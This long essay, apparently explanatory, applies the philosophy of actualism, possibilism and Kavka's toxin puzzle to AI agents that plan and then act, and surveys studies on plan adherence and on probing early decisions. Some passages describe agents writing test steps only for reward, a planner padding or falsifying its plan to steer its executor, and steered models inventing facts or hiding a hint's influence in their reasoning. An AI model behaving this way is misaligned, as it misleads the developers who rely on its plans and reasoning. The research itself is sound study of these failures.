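Some philosophers would say that this calculation excuses the agent too easily. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about a case that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed in an influential 1986 paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the case to Holly Smith. In the encyclopedia's version, a student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will get weaker comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If she agrees but doesn't write them, the student will get no job. She is able to write the comments, but if she agrees, she will keep putting them off.

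*Actualists* say that she should decline, because what would actually happen if she declined is better than what would actually happen if she agreed. *Possibilists* say that she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. They don't disagree about what she can do or what she will do. They disagree about whether her predicted failure should count when she works out what she ought to do. The planner's calculation does count it, so it sides with the actualists. (The debate usually assumes a definite fact about what she would do, whereas the planner has only probabilities. *Probabilism* proposes a solution for people who think that freedom requires an open future.)

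Actualists can point out that following the possibilist's advice may produce the worst available outcome, however bad that is. Their view also fits how sensible people manage their lives. Christopher Woodard's example is a nervous flyer who would never board the plane and so shouldn't buy a ticket, even though buying one and flying would be best. Possibilists reply that Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to agree and write the comments, but that *given* that she won't write them, she ought to decline. These claims are consistent, but in making the second, possibilists concede most of what the planner needs, because a planner that knows how the executor behaves has to choose given that behaviour.

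The main objection to actualism is that it excuses bad conduct. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualism implies that he should kill one today, although he could kill nobody on either day. A milder version of the objection applies to the parser agent. If it often skips tests, actualism permits it to choose a less careful plan than it ought to choose if it reliably followed its plans.

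Possibilism can also be too lenient. The encyclopedia describes Apathetic Andy, who could play video games tonight and give money to charity tomorrow, or read some moral philosophy tonight and then give the same amount. The two courses are equally good, so possibilism permits the games. But Andy will give the money only if he does the reading first. Similarly, a possibilist planner might see no reason to include a reminder to run the tests before the commit, since the agent *could* run them without one.

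Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, but they thought both that Procrastinate ought to say no and that she ought to say yes and then write. She can't do both, but in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they argue that she ought to say no only because she wouldn't write if she said yes. If she did say yes and write, that reason would disappear, and she would have done everything she ought. The first verdict is about her immediate reply, and the second is about the whole course of action. Accepting both means giving up the principle that anyone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) accepts their actualism but argues that, once everyone agrees how the alternatives compare, the dispute about which set of alternatives "ought" refers to is merely verbal.

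Hedden avoids the double verdict by counting only decisions as options. Procrastinate can decide to decline, or decide to accept without yet deciding whether to write the comments, but writing them is not one of her present options. If she believes that she won't write them, deciding to decline has the higher expected utility, so it is the only thing she ought to do.

He denies that this excuses her completely. If weakness of will is a failure of rationality, she is irrational for lacking control over her future self, even though she made the right decision. If she had no good evidence that she would procrastinate, her mistake was believing that she would. A planner could make the same mistake. If the executor would follow the careful plan 90% of the time, choosing that plan would be worth 8, and a planner that still assumed 45% would lose value by choosing the modest plan.

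### What the planner can secure

*Securitism* takes a middle position by treating as fixed only what the agent can't settle now. It grew out of later work by Smith, and Portmore's *What Are Our Options?* gives one version. If nothing Procrastinate could intend today would get the comments written, she should decline, as actualists say. But if a sincere decision to agree and write would last, she should make it, even if she is about to agree in bad faith. Portmore's doctor should give both drugs for the same reason.

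This distinction helps the planner interpret its 45%. The executor may skip the tests because the planner puts them in a vague last line, and it might run them reliably if the plan gave the exact command right after the edit. In that case, the planner should keep the careful plan and make that change. If the executor skips the tests however the plan is worded, the planner should choose the modest plan.

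Portmore also limits the means that an agent may use. Suppose someone could ensure that he eats a healthy dinner only by irrationally believing that his life depended on it. On Portmore's view, he isn't obliged to secure the healthy dinner. Similarly, a planner could try to get its executor to run tests by falsely claiming that an untested commit would erase the project. If the executor would run the tests only because it believed this, testing wouldn't count as an option that the planner had failed to take.

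One objection to securitism is that its advice can change. It may recommend a second-best act for next year because nothing the agent does now would secure the best one, and then recommend the best act when the time comes. The philosopher Jacob Ross built his own theory to avoid this. The change seems less strange in a layered agent, where the planner and the executor choose at different stages. The planner may be right to ask for a small fix, but if the executor restructures the parser anyway, it can and should still run the tests before committing.

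### Is the executor part of the agent?

Baker, in *Knowing Yourself*, traces the whole dispute to uncertainty over whether a person's situation, which includes objects, other people and the person's own skills, also includes the person's will. Procrastinate's failure will be her own free act, so it seems wrong for her to plan around it as she would the weather, but ignoring it would be reckless. Baker thinks ordinary morality implies both judgments and is therefore inconsistent. He calls it inauthentic to treat one's own vices as foreign objects, though he allows that a pathology may be different.

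Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that people should take a "fatalistic attitude" toward an outcome, planning around it without trying to change it, only when their decisions can't affect it. The outcome's probability doesn't settle whether they can. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of a fatal illness whatever they do, so they should plan around that risk even though the outcome is uncertain. Someone who is certain that they will marry their partner still has to decide to do so. A planner that expects the executor to skip the tests therefore needs to know whether its own choices can change that.

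If the executor is a separate model that the planner can't alter, it is much like another person. Actualists and possibilists can then agree that the planner should choose the modest plan, because the planner can't carry out the careful one itself. They can also agree if the executor is unable to follow the plan, like a robot policy that doesn't recognize an object's name. They disagree again when one model both plans and executes. That model can still request the test command when it reaches the commit, so its position is much closer to Procrastinate's.

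Whether the executor's habits count as part of the agent or as outside circumstances depends partly on who is judging what. For the planner's choice, they are circumstances to the extent that nothing the planner writes will change them. A developer assessing the whole agent has no reason to treat them as external, and can conclude that the planner chose well but the agent performed badly. The developer can also repair the executor, which the planner may be unable to do.

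The planner's position also resembles an adviser's. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, imagines a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right. Feldman holds that an adviser should give whatever advice works best, even if it is false. By that reasoning, a planner whose executor skips half the checks it is given might list twice as many as are needed. The plan would then be a way to influence the executor, and it would mislead a developer who read it as a statement of what the agent had decided.

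### When planning pays and acting doesn't

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which you are rewarded for forming an intention, but acting on it would only make you worse off. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if a brain scanner finds at midnight tonight that you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account hours before the time to drink it.

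Intending to drink the toxin is hard because, once the money has arrived, you will have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. If you already plan to change your mind, you don't intend to drink. The contract rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or a hitman to kill you if you don't drink. Kavka argues that repeating "I will drink that toxin" to yourself wouldn't help either, because intentions are dispositions to act based on reasons for acting, not inner performances or commands to oneself. A reward for intending to do something isn't a reason to do it.

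In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele (1992) considers another explanation of the difficulty, that people can't intend to do what they believe they probably won't do. He imagines Ted, who is convinced that an evil genius will make him drink any non-fatal toxin near him. Since Ted expects to drink it anyway, he settles on drinking it and seems to win the money. If the same limit applies to planners, one that puts the chance of following the careful plan at 45% could write that plan but couldn't intend to carry it out.

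Trainers might reward an agent for writing plans with a testing step, and look only at the plan. Without the brain scanner from the toxin offer, they would be rewarding what the agent says, whether or not it intends to test. Wapner (2024) analyses a version of the offer in which an imperfect lie detector assesses what the person says, and puts the accuracy of current detectors at roughly 70–80% for both true and false statements. At 75%, a lie would win the $1 million a quarter of the time, so it would be worth $250,000 on average. Trainers who read only the plan can't detect insincerity at all. Their reward could make "run the tests" more common in plans without giving the agent any reason to run them.

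Unlike the muttering in Kavka's case, which does nothing to make drinking more attractive the next day, a line in a language agent's plan usually stays in the prompt and may influence later actions. A plan that the agent wrote only for the reward could therefore still lead to some testing.

Trainers could instead reward the agent for following its plans, but this would encourage it to choose easy ones. If the executor followed the careful plan 90% of the time, choosing it would be worth 8, compared with 5.7 for the modest plan. But the executor would still follow the modest plan more often, 95% of the time, so this reward would favour the worse choice. Rewarding the result as well would reduce that incentive.

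Some philosophers think that a rational agent could win Kavka's million by keeping its commitment. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, sets out David Gauthier's view that a commitment can itself be a reason to act, provided that keeping it leaves the agent better off than never having made it. A million dollars and a day of illness is better than neither, so on this view it would be rational to drink the toxin. Howard Sobel objected that it is mysterious how merely forming an intention could make an act rational. Mintoff argues that the problems with rival explanations are a reason to take Gauthier's view seriously, without defending it in full.

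Kavka's argument is also weaker when the act is only a minor inconvenience. Sobel describes an offer of a nickel for intending to hand over a red pencil in five minutes, paid whether or not one hands it over. Mintoff thinks a rational person could form that intention and keep it. Running a project's tests usually takes a few minutes, so it is more like handing over a pencil than drinking a toxin.

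### A planner and an executor with different aims

The cases so far did not require the planner and the executor to have different goals. When their goals do differ, each can choose well by its own standards and they can still end up with a result that both consider worse than another they could have had. Hedden discusses an example from Derek Parfit. A young Russian nobleman, a committed leftist, will inherit $100,000 when he is 60. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes. He knows that by 60 he will be a committed rightist and will want to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. At each age he prefers to make his own donation, whatever he does at the other age. But the two donations would cancel each other out, and at both ages he would rather make neither than both.

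Hedden compares this to a prisoner's dilemma between the same man at different ages. In a prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does.

The same thing could happen in a layered agent. Suppose the planner ranks outcomes mainly by how many checks the agent runs, and the executor mainly by how few. The planner can list four well-chosen checks or pad the list to eight. The executor can run the whole list or skip half of it at random. Whatever the other does, the planner gets more checks run by padding and the executor runs fewer by skipping. But if the planner pads and the executor skips, the agent runs four random checks from a list that took longer to write. Both would prefer the four well-chosen checks.

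Many philosophers have treated this kind of self-defeat as proof that something in the agent's preferences is irrational. Hedden disagrees because he thinks rationality applies to each decision, not to the sequence. If the young nobleman can't control what he will do at 60, signing the contract is reasonable, and so is the later donation. But if he knew he could bind his older self, rationality would require him to decide to donate early and not late.

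Whether the planner should have done better therefore depends on whether it could bind the executor. Return to the careful and modest plans, and suppose the planner can have the harness block every commit until the tests have run. If this costs 1 in extra time and raises the chance that the executor follows the careful plan to 99%, choosing the careful plan with the block is worth

$$0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times (-10) - 1 = 8.8$$

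This is better than the modest plan's 5.7, but the planner can choose it only if the agent's developer has given the planner a way to set such a rule. Otherwise, only the developer can choose it.

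## How often do AI agents carry out the plans they state?

The planner in the parser example put the chance that its executor would follow the careful plan at 45%. That example was invented, but several research groups have measured how closely real agents follow their plans. A language agent that has its plan only as text in the prompt seems to carry out most of the individual steps, but on household and coding tasks it carries out the whole plan in order in fewer than three runs out of ten. Some robots write entirely correct plans and then reach for the wrong object.

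These figures depend a great deal on what counts as carrying out a plan, and researchers have defined that in quite different ways.

### Scoring a run against its plan

Oota and colleagues wrote a rule-based checker that passes or fails each run. It first removes lines of the plan that don't call for an action, then tries to match each remaining step to an action by type and object. The run passes only if every step has a match and the matches come in the order the agent declared. Extra actions in between are allowed. In one household task, an agent planned to take a mug from the countertop, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. It had to visit a second countertop to find the mug, but by these rules it kept to its plan because each step still had a matching action in the right order. The checker counts attempted actions, whether or not they worked.

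Liu and colleagues gave partial credit instead. Their score combines three fractions:

$$\text{compliance} = (C \times O \times F)^{1/3}$$

$C$ is the share of the plan's phases that appear anywhere in the run. $O$ is the share that first appear in the right relative order. $F$ is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of distinct phases that appear in the plan, the run or both, so it falls when the agent does kinds of work the plan doesn't mention.

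The parser agent left out only the tests. If we treat its four steps as phases, $C$ and $O$ are both 3/4 and $F$ is 1, which gives a compliance score of about 0.83. Oota and colleagues' checker would fail the run. Neither result reflects how much the missing step mattered.

Both methods also penalize sensible improvisation. An agent that set off to fetch a pen from the kitchen and picked one up on the way, as in Agre and Chapman's example, would fail the pass-or-fail check because no action would match "go to the kitchen". Liu and colleagues found that two of their models often wrote new tests, as the plan required, but also ran the project's existing ones. Running those is useful, but it lowered the models' scores because it wasn't in the plan.

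People also find these judgments hard. Two annotators read 100 of the household runs and independently judged whether the agent had kept to its plan in each one. They agreed on 71. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.35. The checker agreed with each annotator about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.31 and 0.34). It is about as reliable as a single human reader on these tasks, but any adherence rate it produces is rough.

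Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, used language models instead of fixed rules to judge how an agent's goal, plan and actions (the "GPA" of the title) relate to each other. One judge scores *plan quality*, which measures whether the plan suits the goal. Another scores *plan adherence*, which measures whether the actions match each planned step, including steps added during replanning, so an agent can get full marks for following a bad plan. On 59 test runs, the full set of judges found 95% of the 281 errors that human experts had marked, while a single general-purpose judge found at most 55%. These were errors of every kind, so the 95% is not a rate of adherence. Jia and colleagues could not score adherence for two of the three agents they studied, because those agents' records contained no visible plan.

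Following a plan fully isn't always desirable, since some plans can't work. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues call a plan *executable* if each action is allowed in the situation that the earlier actions produce, and *valid* if it also reaches the goal. In one of their tasks, an agent may assign work to a server only if the server has room. An agent that followed its plan perfectly would still break that rule if the plan put too much work on one server. Even for their best configuration, carrying out its output exactly would not have reached the goal on 22% of the solvable tasks.

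### When the plan is only text in the prompt

Oota and colleagues tested three non-frontier models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on four benchmarks. ALFWorld simulates household chores in text, Mind2Web and WebArena consist of tasks on websites, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs in public software projects. The table covers the condition in which the model wrote a plan and then acted one step at a time with the plan in its prompt. It gives the percentage of runs that passed the checker, overall and by the number of steps in the plan. Each range runs from the lowest of the three models to the highest.

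| Benchmark | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 53–92% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 33–48% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 62–73% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 66–85% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench. Some figures for long plans come from few runs. The parser agent had a four-step plan for a coding task, and on SWE-bench the paper's agents followed plans of four or five steps in order about a quarter of the time at best.

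A pass-or-fail measure would fall steeply with plan length even if agents didn't lose track of long plans. If an agent had an 80% chance of carrying out each step in its turn, regardless of earlier steps, it would keep a four-step plan intact 41% of the time and a nine-step plan 13% of the time. DeepSeek-V4's results on Mind2Web are close to that, at 39% for plans of four or five steps and 10% for plans of eight to ten. On ALFWorld the fall is too steep for this explanation. Gemma kept 50% of its plans of four or five steps but only 5% of those with six or seven, where a constant chance per step would predict about 36%. Longer plans were more often hierarchical, with steps nested under subgoals, and the agents rarely carried out hierarchical plans in order. A limit of 24 actions per task may also have cut some runs short.

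The same arithmetic helps reconcile these results with Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's finding that coding agents abandoned 27.7% of their stated steps in developers' real sessions. If an agent has a 72.3% chance of carrying out each step, independently of the others, it will complete a four-step plan only 27% of the time.

The steps may not be independent, however. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) tested how well three widely used coding agents followed the written instructions that software projects keep for them. It checked 2,053 instructions against changes the agents had made in public projects and found an average compliance of 59.8%, but the results were split between instructions agents always followed and instructions they never followed. Developers wrote these instructions, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether agents follow their own plans. If plans work the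 same way, a planner that expected every step to have a 60% chance of being followed would be wrong about most of them, and rewording a step that the executor never follows might help more than shortening the plan.

A plan in the prompt can still have a considerable effect. Liu and colleagues tested eight versions of the plan in SWE-agent's instructions over 21,120 runs. Removing a single phase generally did more harm than removing the whole plan, which suggests the models were not ignoring it. When the instructions told the agent to patch the bug before reproducing it, one model, Devstral-small, tended to reproduce it first anyway. Its trained habits seem to have been stronger than the plan at that point. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, although it clearly improved compliance for only one, DeepSeek-V3. A reminder may therefore help an agent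 stay on the task without changing which phases it completes.

Even following the plan closely did not reliably lead to success. Two of the models in Liu and colleagues' study followed the plan more closely in the runs where they fixed the bug. GPT-5 mini followed it slightly less closely in those runs, perhaps because it followed the plan most closely on the hardest problems, but the difference could be due to chance.

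Putting a plan in the prompt made little difference to how often Oota and colleagues' agents succeeded. DeepSeek-V4 completed 44% of the ALFWorld tasks without a plan and 48% with one. On SWE-bench, it fixed 38% of the bugs without a plan and 36% with one. Poor plans do not seem to explain these results. A judge model gave DeepSeek-V4's ALFWorld plans 2.84 out of 3, as high as in any other condition, yet the agent did better in every condition where a program enforced the plan.

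### Making the program follow the plan

Oota and colleagues tested four executors, which are programs that enforce an agent's plan. With the best one, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 48% to 92%. Its success rate on SWE-bench rose from 36% to 44%, and Gemma's on ALFWorld rose from 15% to 60%. The gains were largest on longer tasks.

The jump to 92% came from the *search* executor, which tried about three candidate plans per task on average, each from a fresh start, so it involved more than closer adherence to a plan. To find out how much the extra attempts contributed, Oota and colleagues ran the agent without a plan three times per task and had the same kind of judge pick the best run. This solved 53% of tasks, or 60% if a task counted as solved when any of the three runs succeeded, so extra attempts alone explain a small part of the gain. But many agents can't start afresh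 for each plan, because some of their actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

The comparison also uses whichever executor performed best on each benchmark. The results are more informative for our purposes when the model chose the type of plan and the program then enforced that choice. In that case, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded on 72% of ALFWorld tasks and about 42% of SWE-bench tasks, still better than with the plan in the prompt. On WebArena it succeeded on 46%, slightly below the 47% it reached with an unenforced plan. The models were also no better at matching a type of plan to a particular task than a random shuffle of their choices would have been.

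The agents often left enforced plans unfinished. The *hierarchical* executor fixed the most bugs on SWE-bench with DeepSeek-V4. Its plans averaged nearly 14 steps, and it carried out 16% of all planned steps. It finished the entire plan on 0.5% of the tasks but fixed 44% of the bugs, so nearly all of those fixes must have come from runs that left part of the plan undone. The completion figures come from a single set of runs, but the gap is too wide for chance to explain.

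Many of the remaining steps may have been unnecessary once the bug was fixed, so stopping early may have been sensible. The *sequential* executor completed 100% of its steps on the same benchmark, probably because it could rewrite the rest of its plan as it went. An agent can therefore reach full adherence by revising its plan to suit its actions. To tell whether a plan guided an agent, we need to know when the agent wrote the version that researchers scored.

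### A planner and an actor that disagree about the world

In some agents, one model plans and another acts, so the two can also have conflicting information. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied such pairs in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, and MiniGrid, a set of grid-based tasks. The planner sets a short subgoal, and the actor picks moves to reach it and reports back. The models included Anthropic's Opus-5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, which are much closer to the frontier than those in Oota and colleagues' experiments.

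In one game, the planner's subgoal called for pushing a box right and then up. The actor saw another box one column further right than it was, so it pushed right twice, which made the puzzle unsolvable. The moves departed from what the planner intended, but the actor was pursuing the subgoal as it understood the board.

To measure such disagreements, Li and colleagues had both models fill in the same short form about the state of the game whenever one handed over to the other. A program then compared the forms and found at least one disagreement in 85% of the failed runs. The actor failed to pursue its subgoal in 31.1% of the failed runs, and in 8.4% one of the models lacked the ability to plan or act well enough. A run could fall into more than one group. On this evidence, the actor in most failed runs was trying to do what the planner had asked.

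The 85% is weaker evidence than it seems, because disagreements are so common. Two copies of Opus-5 disagreed at 26.5% of handovers. If each handover independently had that chance of a disagreement, 84% of runs with six handovers would contain at least one, whether they succeeded or failed. Of the runs in which the actor pursued every subgoal, 82.9% contained at least one disagreement.

Experiments by Li and colleagues are better evidence that the disagreements do harm. In one test, they gave actors subgoals that were impossible to carry out. GPT-5.6-sol returned control to the planner 0.4% of the time without the relevant facts and 94.5% of the time with them. Adding irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. In another test, with GPT-5.6-sol as planner and the related model GPT-5.6-terra as actor, correct information about the game cut disagreements from 61.9% of handovers to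 7.3% and raised success from 47.2% to 84.1%. But correct information would help almost any player, even one without a planner, so the rise in success may not be due only to fewer disagreements.

In the proposed remedy, the program pauses the game when the two forms conflict, shows both models where they disagree, and lets them discuss it before the actor moves. The program adds no outside facts. This raised the success rate on MiniGrid from 38.6% to 54.4% for the same pair of models. Some of the gain may come from the extra thinking time, but the result suggests that resolving disagreements itself helps.

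Replacing the screenshots with text cut the disagreement rate between two copies of GPT-5.6-sol from 41.6% to 2.5%. Much of the disagreement therefore came from reading images. Coding agents work mainly with text, so this kind of mismatch may be rarer for them. It could still happen to the parser agent if its planner treated the project as having tests to run and its executor treated it as having none.

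### Robots with correct plans and wrong movements

Some *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, also write a plan in words before they move. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one to keep an updated text of its overall plan, what it had done and what it had to do next. On simulated tasks like those in its training data, the text was right 100% of the time. Most failures came from the movements. In one case, the model wrote that it needed to pick up the soup and then grasped the cream cheese.

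The model produces movements partly at random, so it may grasp the cream cheese on one attempt and the soup on the next. Wu and colleagues used this variation to make the movements match the text, without retraining the model:

1. The model writes the next step of its plan, such as "pick up the soup".
2. It generates ten candidate sequences of movements for that step.
3. A simulator predicts how each sequence would turn out.
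4. GPT-4o, a separate model that can read images, compares the opening scene and the predicted final scene with the written step, and judges whether the sequence achieves it.
5. The robot performs the first sequence that passes.

If each sequence has a chance $q$ of carrying out the step, and the chances are independent, at least one of $K$ sequences will do so with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^K$$

If each sequence has a 20% chance $q$ of being good, ten sequences include at least one good one 89% of the time. Taking more samples doesn't help if $q$ is zero, and Wu and colleagues report that in practice the method can't succeed if the model never proposes a workable movement.

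On familiar tasks, the method succeeded 94–97% of the time, which Wu and colleagues describe as an 8% improvement from matching the movements to the text. On tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways, it beat the other methods by up to 15%, and increasing the number of candidates from one to ten accounted for a gain of about that size. Its advantage was largest when the researchers changed the camera angle and background. Every method then succeeded less often, but this one still succeeded 45% of the time, over 17 percentage points more than the next best.

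All of these tests ran in simulation, and the same simulator predicted the outcomes, so the robot could in effect try each movement in an exact copy of its world before making it. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings, whose predictions would sometimes be wrong. GPT-4o also made mistakes, especially when something blocked the view. It saw only the first and last images, so it could miss an object that the robot knocked over and set upright in between.

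The filter makes the robot's behaviour depend on the plan. If the text named the butter instead of the soup, the filter would pass different movements. This is useful only when the text is right, because the filter would enforce a wrong plan just as strictly. The method suits these robots because their plans are much more reliable than their movements. Oota and colleagues' SWE-bench agents were often right to leave their plans unfinished, so a similar filter might make them perform worse.

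### Driving models that contradict their reasons

Developers can also train a model to act in line with what it writes. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) worked with a driving model that describes the scene, gives a reason for its next move, names a manoeuvre such as yielding or turning right, and then produces a path for the car. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to check whether each part was consistent with what came before. Its verdicts matched the majority verdict of human annotators 87–95% of the time, depending on the part.

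Before any reward-based training, the model's path matched the named manoeuvre in 60% of test drives and the stated reason in 43%. Foutter and colleagues then rewarded one version only for driving close to an expert's path, which raised the figures to 74% and 59%. They rewarded another version for both accuracy and consistency, with consistency judged by a smaller model trained on Gemini's verdicts. This version reached 83% and 71%, but its paths were about 4% less accurate than those of the version rewarded only for accuracy. Gemini also scored the results, so part of this improvement may reflect Gemini's particular criteria for consistency.

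Foutter and colleagues expected consistent reasoning to matter most in unusual situations, so they edited dangers such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 driving scenes. In a scene with a cyclist, the version trained only on accuracy produced reasoning that called for slowing down but a plan to speed up. The version trained for consistency slowed down. Across all the scenes, however, the consistency-trained version identified the danger and planned a fitting response in only 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo, a leading driving model. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is between about five scenes and three.

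Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that the written reasoning may not have guided the car's path even when the two are consistent, since the model could derive the path directly from the camera images. Their comparison of two versions of Alpamayo somewhat supports this concern, because training often improved the path even when the reasoning did not improve or got worse.

### Instructions that a robot registers and doesn't follow

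Success on a task is even weaker evidence that words guided the robot. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four robot models that complete at least 98% of a standard set of simulated tasks, each of which involves moving a particular object. When the researchers kept each scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object within reach, the robots still went for the original object in 86.5–98.3% of trials, depending on the model. The best model went for the newly named object in 13% of trials. In a further test with real robot arms, two of the models went for the original object in 81% and 94% of trials.

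The likely reason is that each training scene usually came with the same task, so the models could identify the task from the images. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, one model, π0.5, still completed the original task 65% of the time. The instruction mattered more on another set of tasks, where an unrelated sentence cut the same model's success from 98% to 12%.

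Jiang and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a fact from a model's internal activity, and these could accurately identify the object that the new instruction named. However, this information rarely determined which object the robot picked up. Further analysis suggested that the images contributed much more to the movements than the instruction did, and that the model's attention could stay on the original object even when the instruction named another.

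Jiang and colleagues tested instructions from a user rather than a robot's own plan. But the low-level policy of a two-level robot could have the same tendency, and the robot's actions would then differ from its plan only when the plan named an unusual object.

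## Is the choice made before the plan is written?

Researchers have also used probes to look for a language model's choice before the model writes anything. If they can find the choice at that point, the parser agent may have chosen an early commit before it wrote "run the tests", and the plan may have had no part in that choice.

Most of this research is about *written reasoning*, the text a model produces before an answer or action, and about choices much simpler than a four-step plan.

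### How to read a choice and how to change it

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a model's choice between calling a tool and replying without one. They gave requests from two collections, When2Call and BFCL, to two small models that reason in text before acting, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Only some of the requests came with a suitable tool.

As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every piece of text. These numbers are the internal activity that a probe reads. Building a probe takes four steps:

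1. Give the model many requests, and record the numbers at one layer just before it writes the first word of its reasoning.
2. Let the model reason and act, then label each recording "tool" or "no tool" according to what it did.
3. Find a weight for each number so that the weighted sum, converted to a probability, matches the labels as closely as possible.
4. Test the probe on recordings that played no part in step 3.

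The usual score for a probe is the *area under the curve*, the chance that it rates a random "tool" case above a random "no tool" case. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Before the models had written any reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.90 for both models on both collections, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. These early predictions agreed with predictions made at the end of the reasoning over 80% of the time, and the later predictions matched the model's action almost perfectly. Guessing would produce some of that agreement, since calling a tool is the right response to about 57% of the When2Call requests.

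A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, as it did with Jiang and colleagues' robots. *Steering* tests whether changing the activity changes the choice. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the early recordings for the "tool" cases and for the "no tool" cases, and took the difference:

$$v = \mu_{\text{tool}} - \mu_{\text{no tool}}$$

They then added a multiple of this difference to the model's activity $h$ as it ran:

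$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards calling a tool and a negative one pushes it away. At the strongest settings, steering flipped between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the collection and the sign of $\alpha$. The researchers also steered with a direction of similar size taken from an unrelated set of true-or-false questions. This flipped no choices, so the flips don't come simply from disturbing the model.

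### Reasons for a choice that came from outside

In one test, the user asked the model to "play baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The probe estimated the probability of a tool call at 0.16, and the unsteered model replied that it couldn't play the song. When the researchers steered it towards a tool call, the model again noted that the tool only changed the volume. It then reasoned that the user might be asking for the song through that tool, concluded that calling the tool was correct, and set the volume to 100.

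Two other language models classified how steering had changed each response. They agreed on a category for 58 of the When2Call cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. Steering away from tools more often led to long hesitation. When one user asked for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, the probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.9992. The steered model questioned whether the tool needed a state as well as a city, then asked the user for more details.

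Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found similar justifications when they steered five small models on yes-or-no questions. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the answer it gave after steering. In other cases, a model stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. A random push of the same size also flipped some answers, though fewer than the push along the probe's direction.

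These experiments show that models *can* write plausible reasons for a choice researchers imposed on them. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for the same behaviour without steering in *Catching rationalization in the act*. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured answer B. Sometimes a model switched to the hinted answer and wrote reasoning that never mentioned the hint. Probes applied to the model's activity before it wrote anything predicted these switches with an area under the curve of 0.65 to 0.82.

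A model that gave the hinted answer might have chosen it anyway. The early probes distinguished answers influenced by the hint from those the model would have given regardless about as well as GPT-5-nano, a language model that read the entire written reasoning. Probes at the end of the reasoning did better. So the hint's influence was easier to find in the model's internal activity than in its written reasoning. But scores of 0.65 to 0.82 are well below those for tool calls and leave a lot of room for the outcome to change.

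### Answers that stop changing early

Researchers can also look for early choices without reading internal activity. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made a model answer before any reasoning, then cut off its reasoning after each sentence and made it answer again. Averaged over their tasks, Qwen3-4B's answer changed in 32% of cases. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens (short pieces of text) on average.

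That average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The table gives the percentage of cases where the answer never changed, for Qwen3-4B and for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B at its medium reasoning setting.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98% | 93% |
| Writing a search query | 54% | 88% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 59% | 50% |
| Maths problems with numeric answers | 19% | 8% |

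The study's title fits tool choice well, but not the maths problems, where models usually changed their answers at least once. Some of the text after the last change may also be checking rather than explanation. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total is still checking, because a different second total would have changed their answer. Still, much of the later text was unnecessary. When Datta and colleagues used a probe to decide when Qwen3-4B should stop reasoning, they saved about 500 tokens per question and lost less than 2% in accuracy.

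Cox and colleagues also found that the results depended on the task. Their early probes scored above 0.9 on most tasks but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally improved accuracy most. The largest Gemma model they tested got 65% of the deduction questions right without reasoning and 90% with it. An answer is harder to predict beforehand when the model has to work it out in text.

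### Why an early signal may not be a decision

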